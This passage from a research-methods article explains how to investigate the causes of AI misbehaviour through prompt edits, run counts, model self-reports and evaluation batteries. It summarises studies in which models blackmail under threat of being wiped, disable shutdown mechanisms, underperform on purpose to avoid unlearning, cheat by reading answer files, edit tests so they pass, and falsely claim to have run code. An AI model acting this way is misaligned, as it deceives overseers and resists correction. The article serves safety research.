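| The review states that the operations are lawful | Little change | Large fall | Little change | 56% |
| The review states that investors face no losses | Little change | Little change | Large fall | 54% |
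| The email goes to a reporter | Little change or a rise | Large fall | Large fall | 29% |

The investigator should replace a prediction of a "large fall" with a number, such as "below 40%", or they may later accept any drop as confirmation. If the predicted result of an edit is the same for every motive, the edit can't help the investigator choose between them, however large its effect.

The first three results suggest that the abuses were the main cause. The abuses alone don't explain the last result, since a model that objected to them should have been at least as willing to tell a reporter. Disclosure was highest when the email went to the company's board (88%), followed by new investors (65%) and a prospective buyer of the company (56%). It was much lower for the regulator that licenses the company (23%), an internal newsletter (16%) and the company's landlords (11%). Singh and colleagues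 conclude that the model discloses mainly to protect people who are about to make a financial decision on incomplete information.

That is plausible, but the recipients differ in their right to see the review as well as in the money they have at stake. The review is an internal document, which a board is entitled to see and a reporter isn't. A model that disclosed only to people entitled to the information could produce much the same ranking. To separate the two explanations, an investigator could address the email to the company's outside auditor, who is entitled to the facts but isn't investing, and to a customer about to place a large order, who has money at stake but no right to internal documents.

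Protecting the company seems to matter little. Adding a warning that disclosure would cause the company significant damage left the rate at 64%, and a warning that it would probably ruin the company lowered it only to 57%. Removing the remark about the automated workflow lowered the rate by 14 points, to 51%. With the harmless review, the model disclosed nothing with or without the remark, so the remark makes disclosure more likely only when there is something to disclose. The effect of the abuses is about twice that of the remark, although the researchers describe it as roughly three times that of any other single factor.

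### Causes that hide behind other causes

Disclosure fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. One of these was the company's country. The company is based in Myanmar too, and moving it to Sweden in the original scenario changed the rate only from 65% to 59%, which looks like a reason to drop the country from the list. Another was a sentence in the review noting that investor materials described the client as "regional security services" without naming it. With the ethical and legal triggers already gone, the four combinations gave these rates:

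| | Sentence about investor materials kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Removing the sentence alone raised the rate by one point, and changing the country alone lowered it by five. If the effects added up, making both changes would give a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 3%, and the 11-point gap is called an interaction. Singh and colleagues attribute it to substitution: the model could object without relying on the country as long as it could still object that the company was misleading investors. An investigator who tested only one factor at a time would have dismissed both.

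The interaction is less certain than it appears in the table, because with 100 runs in each cell, an 11-point interaction would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. It looks stronger when measured in odds instead of percentage points, so the conclusion depends partly on the scale. But the possibility of hidden causes matters in practice, because a developer who removes the main trigger may find that the behaviour persists for reasons that seemed irrelevant before.

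### Why the most-cited motive was not the strongest cause

In another experiment, the model had to justify each change it made to the email. Almost every justification for a disclosure mentioned protecting investors (97% or 100%) and legal compliance (96% or 97%); the post gives two figures for each. Fewer (84%) mentioned ethical concerns, yet removing the abuses changed the model's behaviour most.

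The first figure measures how often the model gives a reason, and the second measures how much its behaviour depends on the corresponding fact. Protecting investors can justify almost any disclosure to them, so the model can cite it every time without it determining the decision. The researchers suggest that the model over-reports motives that sound like obligations. The format may also have encouraged this, since an audit note is a natural place for legal and financial reasons.

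The experimental ranking has weaknesses too. The review warned of damage to reputation and conflict with investors' ethical rules. Both risks shrink when the product tracks vehicles, so concern for investors may explain some of the 30-point drop. The statement that investors faced no losses left the abuses in place, and the model could still have inferred a risk to investors from them. The abuses are probably the largest single cause, but it is unclear by how much.

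### One instruction in the blackmail and shutdown scenarios

The blackmail prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its situation and goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the model's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Most of the blackmail in that scenario therefore depended on a sentence that a reader might have dismissed as background.

The threat of a wipe was present in both conditions, so the experiment does not measure its effect. Measuring it requires four conditions: the threat and the instruction together, each alone, and neither. *SchemeArena* (2026) uses this design to study covert misbehaviour by agents, varying pressure and an explicit long-term goal. Adding the goal raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in the four models tested, and the paper identifies goals, not pressure, as the main driver.

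Nudges of this kind seem to matter in other test scenarios too. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), who also built an automated investigator to run such experiments, found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Kroiz and Singh likewise warn that a scenario can be contrived in many ways, and think it is worth ruling these out before studying motives.

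Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined a scenario in which models disabled a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems, although they had been instructed to allow themselves to be shut down. The models had also been instructed to complete the problems, and what looks like self-preservation seemed to be confusion about which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models no longer disabled the mechanism.

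This is good evidence that ambiguity was necessary for the behaviour in that scenario. It is weaker evidence against any tendency to self-preservation, because a firmer instruction might suppress a weak tendency as well as clear up a misunderstanding. A useful test would schedule the shutdown after the last problem, when a model that interfered only to finish its work would no longer have a reason to do so.

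### How many runs an experiment needs

If the behaviour occurs at rates p₁ and p₂ in two conditions with n runs each, the 95% margin on the difference is approximately:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the fall from 65% to 35%, both products are 0.2275. With 30 runs per condition, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.2275/30 + 0.2275/30) ≈ 0.24

The difference is 30 points, with a margin of error of 24, so the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 54 points. With 100 runs per condition, the margin shrinks to 13 points, which gives a range of 17 to 43. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

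Small samples are enough to detect large effects. Anthropic describes an automated pipeline that measures the effect of each prompt edit over 30 responses. That is plenty for an effect as large as the one Karvonen and colleagues found when they renamed a function's parameters, but far too few for the smaller effects in the email study. An investigator needs about 370 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55%, compared with about 40 for a fall from 65% to 35%.

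Singh and colleagues mention 70 runs in which the model disclosed to investors, which at a rate of 65% implies about 108 runs in the original condition. If the edited conditions had a similar number of runs, the margins of error for the legal and investor edits were about 13 points. The effects of those edits, 9 and 11 points, could then be due to chance, but the drop from the abuses edit could not.

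Rare behaviour needs even more runs. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time and an edit does nothing, about 13% of experiments with 100 edited runs will show no misbehaviour (0.98¹⁰⁰), and the edit will appear to have stopped it. Testing many edits also produces false discoveries. With 20 useless edits and the usual 95% standard, the chance that at least one seems to work is 64%. The remedy is to repeat any promising comparison with fresh runs and count only those.

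### When an edit changes more than intended

More runs reduce chance error, but if the edit is badly designed, they still measure the wrong thing. Singh and colleagues describe several edits that went wrong.

In one scenario, DeepSeek R1 takes an arithmetic test and reads that a score above 50% will lead to unlearning, a form of retraining that removes the ability. It deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its traces suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, so the researchers added a sentence saying that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability. Underperformance fell only to 34.9%, which could suggest that misunderstanding explained less than half of it. But the traces showed that the model often quoted the new sentence and then found reasons to discount it. More thorough edits, which made clear that the warning wasn't addressed to the model, together reduced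 the rate to 4.2%. These edits may also have made the threat seem less real, so they don't fully separate misunderstanding from self-preservation.

In another scenario, Kimi K2 Thinking has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the "higher" or "lower" replies are false. It cheated in 76.8% of runs by opening the file that contained the answer. The researchers presented the task as a casual game to see whether the formal test setting encouraged cheating, and the rate dropped to 56.5%. But the casual version also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate the effect of the formal setting.

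The first safeguard is to read the traces produced after the edit. In the email study, the switch to vehicles eliminated human rights from the model's justifications, but ethical motives still appeared in 26% of them, so the edit had not removed everything it was meant to. Because traces can omit influences, an investigator should also build checks into the experiment.

A placebo edit changes about as much text as the original edit, in a similar place, but does not change the suspected cause. In the blackmail scenario, this could be deleting a different instruction of about the same length. If the blackmail rate falls just as far, the content of the original instruction did not matter. In the email study, the added warning about damage to the company was close to a placebo edit. It left the rate almost unchanged, which suggests that an extra sentence does not alter the rate by itself.

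Trying several wordings shows whether the result depends on one phrase. In a variant of the email scenario, the surveillance was used to relocate people for government building projects. A general statement that this was lawful reduced disclosure from 62% to 33%, but a statement citing specific laws reduced it only to 46%. The researchers could not explain why the more detailed statement had less effect, and part of the gap may be chance, but testing only one wording would have given a misleadingly precise estimate of the effect.

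It also helps to vary the suspected cause gradually and in both directions. As the researchers made the replies in the number game more accurate, cheating gradually declined, reaching 8.1% when every reply was true. A side effect of one phrase in the prompt is unlikely to produce such a steady trend. If difficulty is the cause, making the replies less accurate than they originally were should increase cheating, unless the cheating rate is already near its maximum.

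Finally, an investigator can remove the factor from the original scenario and add it to a harmless one. Removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on the factor in that scenario, while adding it tests whether the factor is enough to produce the behaviour without the rest of the scenario. The behaviour depended on the remark about the automated workflow, but the remark wasn't enough to produce it in a harmless scenario.

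Some edits unavoidably change two things, so the investigator needs a separate test for the unwanted change. In a scenario about a sabotaged evaluation, R1 finds a note in which an earlier copy of itself admits to making the questions easy, to keep the model out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. This fell to 7.4% when the note came from a human employee. R1 may have been acting consistently with its earlier copy, or it may have found the employee's note less believable. Singh and colleagues checked the traces for doubts about the note and found them at similar rates, 12.2% for the earlier copy and 16.6% for the employee. This is evidence against the second explanation, to the extent that written doubts reflect what the model relied on.

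### When the incident cannot be rerun exactly

All these experiments start from a scenario the investigator can rerun at will, but real incidents often involve live websites, lost files or a retired model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a common process for investigating AI incidents, cites earlier work that treats the randomness of model decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. However, an investigator only needs to recreate the conditions closely and measure how often the behaviour returns, not reproduce the same run.

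If the investigator has the transcript and can still run the model, they can load the transcript up to the step before the act and have the model continue from there many times. This needs no working environment until the model makes a new tool call. From then on, the investigator has to restore saved files or have another language model simulate the tools' outputs. Editing the transcript is riskier than editing the scenario and rerunning it from the start, because the model wrote its earlier steps in response to the original text, and those steps may contradict the edit.

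If details of the original setting are missing, several reconstructions that fill the gaps differently are better than one. If the same cause shows up in all of them, the finding does not depend on any one guess. Anthropic cautions that simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones, so edits to each reconstruction reveal little until it has reproduced the behaviour. Failing to reproduce the behaviour does not rule it out, since a rare act can easily be absent from 100 reruns.

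When the original model is no longer available, as in the Hugging Face incident, a related model is a poor substitute. In the number game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs, but Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6%. An experiment on a related model can suggest a cause but cannot confirm that it operated in the original.

If the investigator cannot run a suitable model, they can still compare existing transcripts, for example those of agents that did and did not see a particular message before acting. Agents that saw the message may have differed in other ways, such as how long they had been running or how badly they were stuck. Matching agents on these details helps, but the investigator can only match on what the transcripts recorded.

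## Asking the model about its own behaviour

An investigator who can still run the model can ask it what happened. This takes one prompt instead of hundreds of reruns, and outsiders can do it without access to the raw reasoning. But a self-report is more text from the model under investigation, so it needs checking.

### Four questions and how to check the answers

The investigator of the leap-year case could ask the agent four kinds of question, and each needs a different check:

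| Question | In the leap-year case | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | "Did you change the test file?" | Compare the answer with the tool calls, or with logs the agent couldn't alter |
| Why did you do it? | "Did the demand for a passing suite influence you?" | Remove the demand, rerun many times and see whether the edits become rarer |
| What would you do if the input changed? | "Would you have edited the test if the instruction had mentioned the bug?" | Run the changed version many times and compare the result with the prediction |
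| What are you computing now? | "Is the number 365 on your mind as you read this file?" | Alter the model's activations and see whether the report changes with them |

The record already shows what the agent did, so asking the agent about it mainly tests its honesty. If it denies an edit that appears in the tool calls, its other answers deserve little trust. An honest answer proves less, because the agent can reread the transcript.

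A model's explanations of its behaviour and its predictions about it both need to be tested by experiment. The motives a model cites most often may not be the ones its behaviour depends on most, as in the study of the funding email. Suppose the agent predicts that it would have repaired the function if the instruction had mentioned the bug. When it was rerun with that instruction, it edited the test in only one of 40 runs, which supports the prediction. But most people who knew nothing about the agent would have guessed the same, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the agent has special knowledge of itself.

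### Privileged access

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact more reliably than an outside reader who has the same text. If models lack such access, asking the agent about its edit is no better than asking another capable model that has read the transcript.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a borderline case in which a model writes a short text and then estimates whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They are willing to call this a minimal form of introspection because the temperature did affect the estimate. However, anyone who read the text could make the same estimate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a stricter standard that Song and others proposed, which counts a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or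 less.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves by comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its output, and trained a different model on the same facts about the first. On new prompts, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. However, self-prediction failed on long outputs, and models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy (their tendency to agree with the user). These failures matter because investigators usually ask about long runs and unwelcome influences.

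A model could pass this test by internally working out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then reporting the second character of that answer. That would count as privileged access, but not as knowledge of its reasons. The leap-year agent might correctly predict that it would edit the test without being able to identify why.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. They tested 21 open models without special training. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, measured how much more probable the model made one than the other, and also asked it which was better. Some of the models were near twins, such as copies of OLMo that began training from different random numbers. If a model had privileged access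 to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match its twin's. Instead, one model's answers matched another's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, but comparing a model with itself brought no additional gain.

Both results could be right, because training may create an ability that models otherwise lack. But GPT-4o and Llama 70B are not nearly identical, so their dissimilarity may explain an unknown part of the 17-point gap.

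### Injecting a concept

To check a report about what a model is computing, researchers need to know something about its internal state in advance. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put it there himself, using several of Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the model's activations when it is about to respond to "Tell me about" followed by a word. Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a list of numbers that represents this one.
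2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, and that some trials are controls with no injection.
3. Add the numbers to the activations in one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the response is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the word.

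The order matters in the last step because a model that has already written the word could infer the injection from its own output.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 control trials. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. In many of the failed trials, it did not detect the injection. In one where the injected word was "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm.

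These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20% of them. After a "no", the probability that there was an injection is still 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. After a "yes", it is close to 100%. Even if the true false positive rate were 3%, about the highest rate consistent with no false positives in 100 control trials, the probability after a "yes" would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.015), or 87%.

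Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what investigators want to know. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as if Opus 4.1 had written it. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The claim that it had intended the word was false, since the model had not written it.

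### What the model detects

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports it in Qwen-32B and finds signs of it in two larger models. Researchers agree less about what these models detect.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two of the largest open models could detect that a concept had been injected but not identify it. Their wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept, and the most common one in both models was "apple". When a model did name the right concept, the researchers think the injection had just made it more likely to talk about that concept. In Lindsey's study, when nothing was injected, "apple" was also one of the words named most often by a variant of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. A model may therefore correctly report that something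 unusual happened but invent the details.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel question whether models detect the injection itself. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections too, but their only other option was to answer that nothing had happened. When the researchers added the option of a manipulated prompt, the models still could not tell manipulated prompts from injections. Llama performed near chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. This suggests that the models were detecting a general irregularity. The researchers had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, so the result may not apply to those models.

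Detecting an injection may also be easier than it seems. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Before the model had any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Early in the model's training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model was at chance. By the end of the base model's training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

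So an injection can leave a trace that almost any mechanism could detect. Rubin and colleagues don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe, and don't rule out introspection. But a model that can locate a large artificial disturbance may still be unable to report why it edited a test, which involves no such disturbance.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Ordinary training rewards models for accurate statements about the world more than for accurate statements about themselves. Several groups have tried to change that.

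In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a confession, a separate account of whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating did not lower the model's reward. The model often admitted to lies and omissions in its answers, and the training made its confessions modestly more honest. But a model can confess only to failures it recognises, so if the leap-year agent sincerely believed that 366 was a mistake, it would have nothing to confess, and the investigator would still not know why it believed this.

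*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with why a model gave its answer. The researchers gave models a question with a suggested answer and asked them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. When a model gave the suggested answer, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked again four times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the same answer came back at most once, and left out cases where it came back twice. They counted it as not influential if the answer came back three or four times, or if the model hadn't followed the suggestion in the first place.

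This allows two kinds of error. An omission leaves out a suggestion that mattered, and a false attribution names one that didn't. Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always or never names the suggestion scores 0.50. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it mattered, which sounds fairly honest, but also in 65% of the cases where it didn't. Its omission rate was 29% and its false attribution rate 65%:

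1 − (0.29 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.53

GPT-5.5 did better, scoring 0.66, the highest of the eleven frontier models tested. Nine of the eleven named an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini would rank first in a study that counted only omissions.

Zhou and colleagues then trained each of four open models on its own responses, replacing only the final line with the correct attribution. Balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Qwen3-8B's omissions fell from 100% to 14%, while its false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, so that training would not help an investigator who can read only final answers.

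Part of the improvement is easy to get. Models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them, so naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it already scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on the harder cases, where the model adopts the suggestion but might have given the same answer anyway. The labels are also rough, since an answer that a model gives 30% of the time without the suggestion has a 65% chance of appearing at most once in four tries.

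The skill transferred only partly to other kinds of information. A model trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even the full training hardly improved Qwen3-8B's reports about notes in the system prompt, which often contains the instructions an investigator suspects of influencing the model. Zhou and colleagues present their results as evidence of accurate attribution, not of introspection.

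### A separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) describes a way to train a model to answer many kinds of question about itself. The researchers added an observer to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. This is a new role in the conversation, like the user or the assistant, that only answers questions about the assistant. The observer runs on the same weights as the assistant and has access to the same activations. The assistant never receives the questions put to the observer or its answers, so they can't affect what the assistant does next.

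Separating the observer role from the assistant role lets the researchers reward the observer for accuracy alone, while the assistant keeps its usual training to be helpful and agreeable. For some training questions, the observer had to predict what the assistant was about to do, and the researchers took the correct answers from five sampled responses. For others, it had to infer the hidden instruction that a response had been written under, such as to talk like a pirate. The researchers later taught the observer to reason before answering, partly by having it predict the effects of edits to a prompt.

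In one example, the assistant claimed to have run code when it hadn't. When the user asked, the assistant repeated the claim, but the observer reported that it was false.

The evaluation covered sycophancy, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about identity or about running code, and estimates that shifted with irrelevant stakes. It scored each method by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen case of the behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Chance level is 0.5. For example, if three cheating runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest runs score 0.5 and 0.2, the cheating run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

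| Who answers the question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the same kind of training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant, asked directly in a follow-up | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

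The researchers take the last two rows as evidence of privileged access, because these larger models had the same training data but not Qwen's weights. The missing weights are probably part of the explanation, but both models scored well below an outside model that had no such training, so something else must have held them back. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, and a near twin of Qwen would have been a better comparison. An activation-reading tool scored 0.796 on these tests, lower than the observer, but predicted the assistant's future responses better (71% correct against 63%).

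The results come from one model, and the researchers sampled its transcripts with reasoning turned off, so they could not compare the observer with a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Some test sets are small. The one for cheating on code has 40 items, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.1 on a score near 0.9. The question in that set is whether a proposed action should go ahead, which an outsider can judge without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

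When the observer reasoned before answering, its mean score fell to 0.823, about the same as that of GLM-5.3, an outside model that also reasoned first (0.822). The researchers suspect the answer format caused the drop, because the reasoning version has to write out a single probability, while the score without reasoning uses the model's exact token probabilities.

Training the observer also changed the assistant. When asked direct follow-up questions about its own transcripts, the retrained assistant scored 0.892, almost as high as the observer. The reason is unclear, but the result shows that the two roles are not independent, and a badly trained assistant might corrupt its observer. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade them.

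### Questioning a model in practice

Most investigators have to question a model that has had no such training. They should ask each question in a fresh copy of the original context. If they ask two questions in the same conversation, the first answer may influence the second to be consistent with it. Starting each time from the same saved transcript also lets investigators ask a question 20 times and report how often each answer occurs. In a new chat without the transcript, the model can only guess at what it did.

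The wording of a question can affect the model's answer as much as the facts do. With Lindsey's detailed prompt, Opus 4.1 never reported an injection in the control trials. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection. An investigator should therefore try several neutral wordings and include some questions whose true answer is no. In the leap-year case, the instructions contained no deadline, so they could ask whether a deadline influenced the edit. If the agent says it did, its agreement that the demand for a passing suite influenced the edit is very weak evidence.

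It also helps to paste in the transcript as a document and ask what "the assistant" did and why, because the model then has less reason to defend its earlier claims, though this doesn't always improve accuracy. On 489 questions about how it would respond to a prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 58% of the time when asked directly and 50% when asked as an outside reader of the conversation. It is best to ask both ways and look into any disagreement. Asking about the future may work better than asking about the past, since the tests with irrelevant stakes suggest that models more readily predict a bias in their next answer than admit one in their last.

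The model's answer is a hypothesis for the next experiment. Suppose the leap-year agent replies that a comment calling the project "unmaintained" made the expected value look outdated. The investigator deletes the comment and reruns the task 100 times. If the agent still edits the test in about 30 runs, the comment was probably not an important cause. If it edits the test in only five, the investigator has found, through the self-report, a cause that nobody had thought to test, whether the agent had privileged access to it or guessed well.

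## Building an evaluation battery that can tell explanations apart

Deleting one comment and rerunning the leap-year project shows how much that comment matters there. A developer deciding where to use the agent also needs an evaluation battery to find out whether the agent alters tests in other projects, and under what conditions.

Suppose an investigator gives the agent 40 projects, each with a correct test that fails because of a fault in the code, and the agent edits the test in 30% of runs. The investigator can use that rate to compare the agent with another one or with its next version. The rate doesn't explain the edits, because an agent that misjudges tests, one that takes instructions too literally and one that seeks a high score could all reach 30%. These agents would edit tests in different situations, so the investigator can measure the rate under several conditions and compare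 the pattern with what each explanation predicts.

A single score can also improve for an unexpected reason. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a model has to choose between options, one of them tied to the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less when allowed more reasoning. The transcripts showed that it had increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing more evenly.

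### Defining the construct

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language model benchmarks (standard sets of tests) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks measure abilities, but Bean and colleagues note that definitions are often contested in alignment research too, such as that of "harmlessness".

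"Willingness to cheat" has the same problem. A more usable definition for the leap-year case would be altering or disabling a correct check instead of fixing the fault it detects. This excludes correcting faulty tests, which is part of the job. The definition also covers switching off a style checker or loosening an error tolerance, so the 40 projects should include those shortcuts too.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check whether tests measure the intended construct. Scores on different tests of the same construct should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores for other constructs (discriminant validity). If the agents that edit the most tests also disable the most style checks, the two shortcuts probably reflect something in common. But if those agents are simply the worst programmers,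 the battery may be measuring inability.

Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such interfering skills separately. Here the investigator could write-protect the test files and count how many of the 40 faults the agent can repair, since an agent that can't repair a fault has a different reason to edit the test than one that can.

### Versions on which the explanations disagree

Three rival explanations could account for the edits. The agent may be confused and wrongly conclude that the test's expected value is a mistake. It may be overly obedient, believing that its whole job is to make the test suite pass and that editing a test is a legitimate way to do so. Or it may be reward-seeking and do whatever it expects to score well, regardless of what the user wants.

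The investigator writes five versions of each project, which differ from the original in one respect each. Every version states how the work will be scored. Without that, a new instruction might also change the agent's guess about the scoring, and the test couldn't separate obedience from reward-seeking. In all versions but one, the visible test suite decides the score. All the figures here are invented:

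| Version | Predicted edits if confused | If obedient | If reward-seeking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "Make the test suite pass" | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| A comment gives an official source for the expected value | Below 10% | About 30% | About 30% | 27% |
| The instruction is "Find out why the test fails and fix the cause" | About 30% | Below 10% | About 30% | 8% |
| Hidden tests, which the agent can't edit, decide the score | About 30% | About 30% | Below 10% | 26% |
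| The expected value really is wrong | Above 90% | Above 90% | Above 90% | 94% |

The results fit obedience best. A real agent's behaviour may have a mixture of causes, which can also show up in the table. If a third of the edits came from confusion, for example, the comment should have lowered the rate to about 20%.

The last version is a control in which the test is faulty and editing it is correct. All three explanations predict the same rate of edits here, so the control doesn't help to choose between them, but it does help to interpret the other results. If the agent edits correct and faulty tests equally often, it isn't telling them apart. And if the developer retrains the agent and its edits to correct tests fall to 2%, the developer can use the control to check whether the agent has become more careful or has just stopped editing test files.

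Other explanations may also fit the table. For example, the explanation that the agent edits tests to save effort fits about as well as obedience does. An official source for the value and a different scoring rule wouldn't change how much work a repair takes, but an order to find the cause would, because finding the cause is most of the work. A sixth version, in which the repair is as short as the edit, would help to separate the two explanations.

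### How many scenarios and how many runs

With ten runs of each version, the battery takes 40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 runs. More runs of the same projects would add little, because runs of one project resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between projects: 0 if the agent edits equally often in all of them, and 1 if each project always ends the same way. For m projects with k runs each, the number of unrelated runs that would carry the same information about the overall rate is:

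m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 400 runs of one version are again worth about 73. Spreading the same 400 runs over more projects makes a large difference:

| Projects | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent unrelated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 133 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 267 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 79 |

Running the same 40 projects ten times as often would add only as much information as six more unrelated runs. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a typical smaller study, with 16 scenarios and five runs of each per condition. At the same correlation, those 80 runs per condition would provide about as much information as 27 unrelated runs.

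Repeats still help to find the projects with mixed outcomes, which are the most useful for identifying causes. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, the scenarios with middling average scores varied most between runs, while those with very high or very low averages hardly varied. Small differences in the interaction can lead to a high or low score in the middling scenarios.

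The resemblance between runs matters less when comparing versions, if the investigator compares each project with itself. A project that tempts the agent in one version probably tempts it in the others, and subtraction removes that shared tendency. The investigator calculates how much the change of instruction lowers the rate in each of the 40 projects, then averages these falls. Suppose the average is 22 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is 25 / √40, or about 4 points, so the true average fall is probably between 14 and 30 points. If the other comparisons are about as precise, the falls of 3 and 4 points for the comment and the hidden tests could be due to chance, but they could also reflect real effects of 10 points or so. Confusion and reward-seeking may therefore still explain some of the edits.

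### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose the agent disables no security checks in 300 unrelated runs. If the true rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the rate could be as high as 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember. An agent that handles 50,000 tasks a day and disables a check in 100 of them would have about a 55% chance of passing this test. If the judge model catches only 80% of real cases, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.2%.

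The bound rises much further if runs of the same project are correlated. With ten runs of each of 30 projects and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent runs, and the bound is about 5%. If no events occur, the investigator can't estimate the correlation from the results and has to take it from a similar battery or assume the worst case, in which each project always ends the same way. That leaves 30 independent observations and a bound of about 10%.

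These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the sample. If every sampled project was a small Python program with a patient user, the bounds don't cover what the agent does in a large system an hour before a deadline.

### Petri

Writing 40 projects in five versions takes a lot of work, and researchers increasingly have models do it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph describing a situation. The auditor turns it into a system prompt, plays the user, makes up the outputs of the target's tools, and can roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

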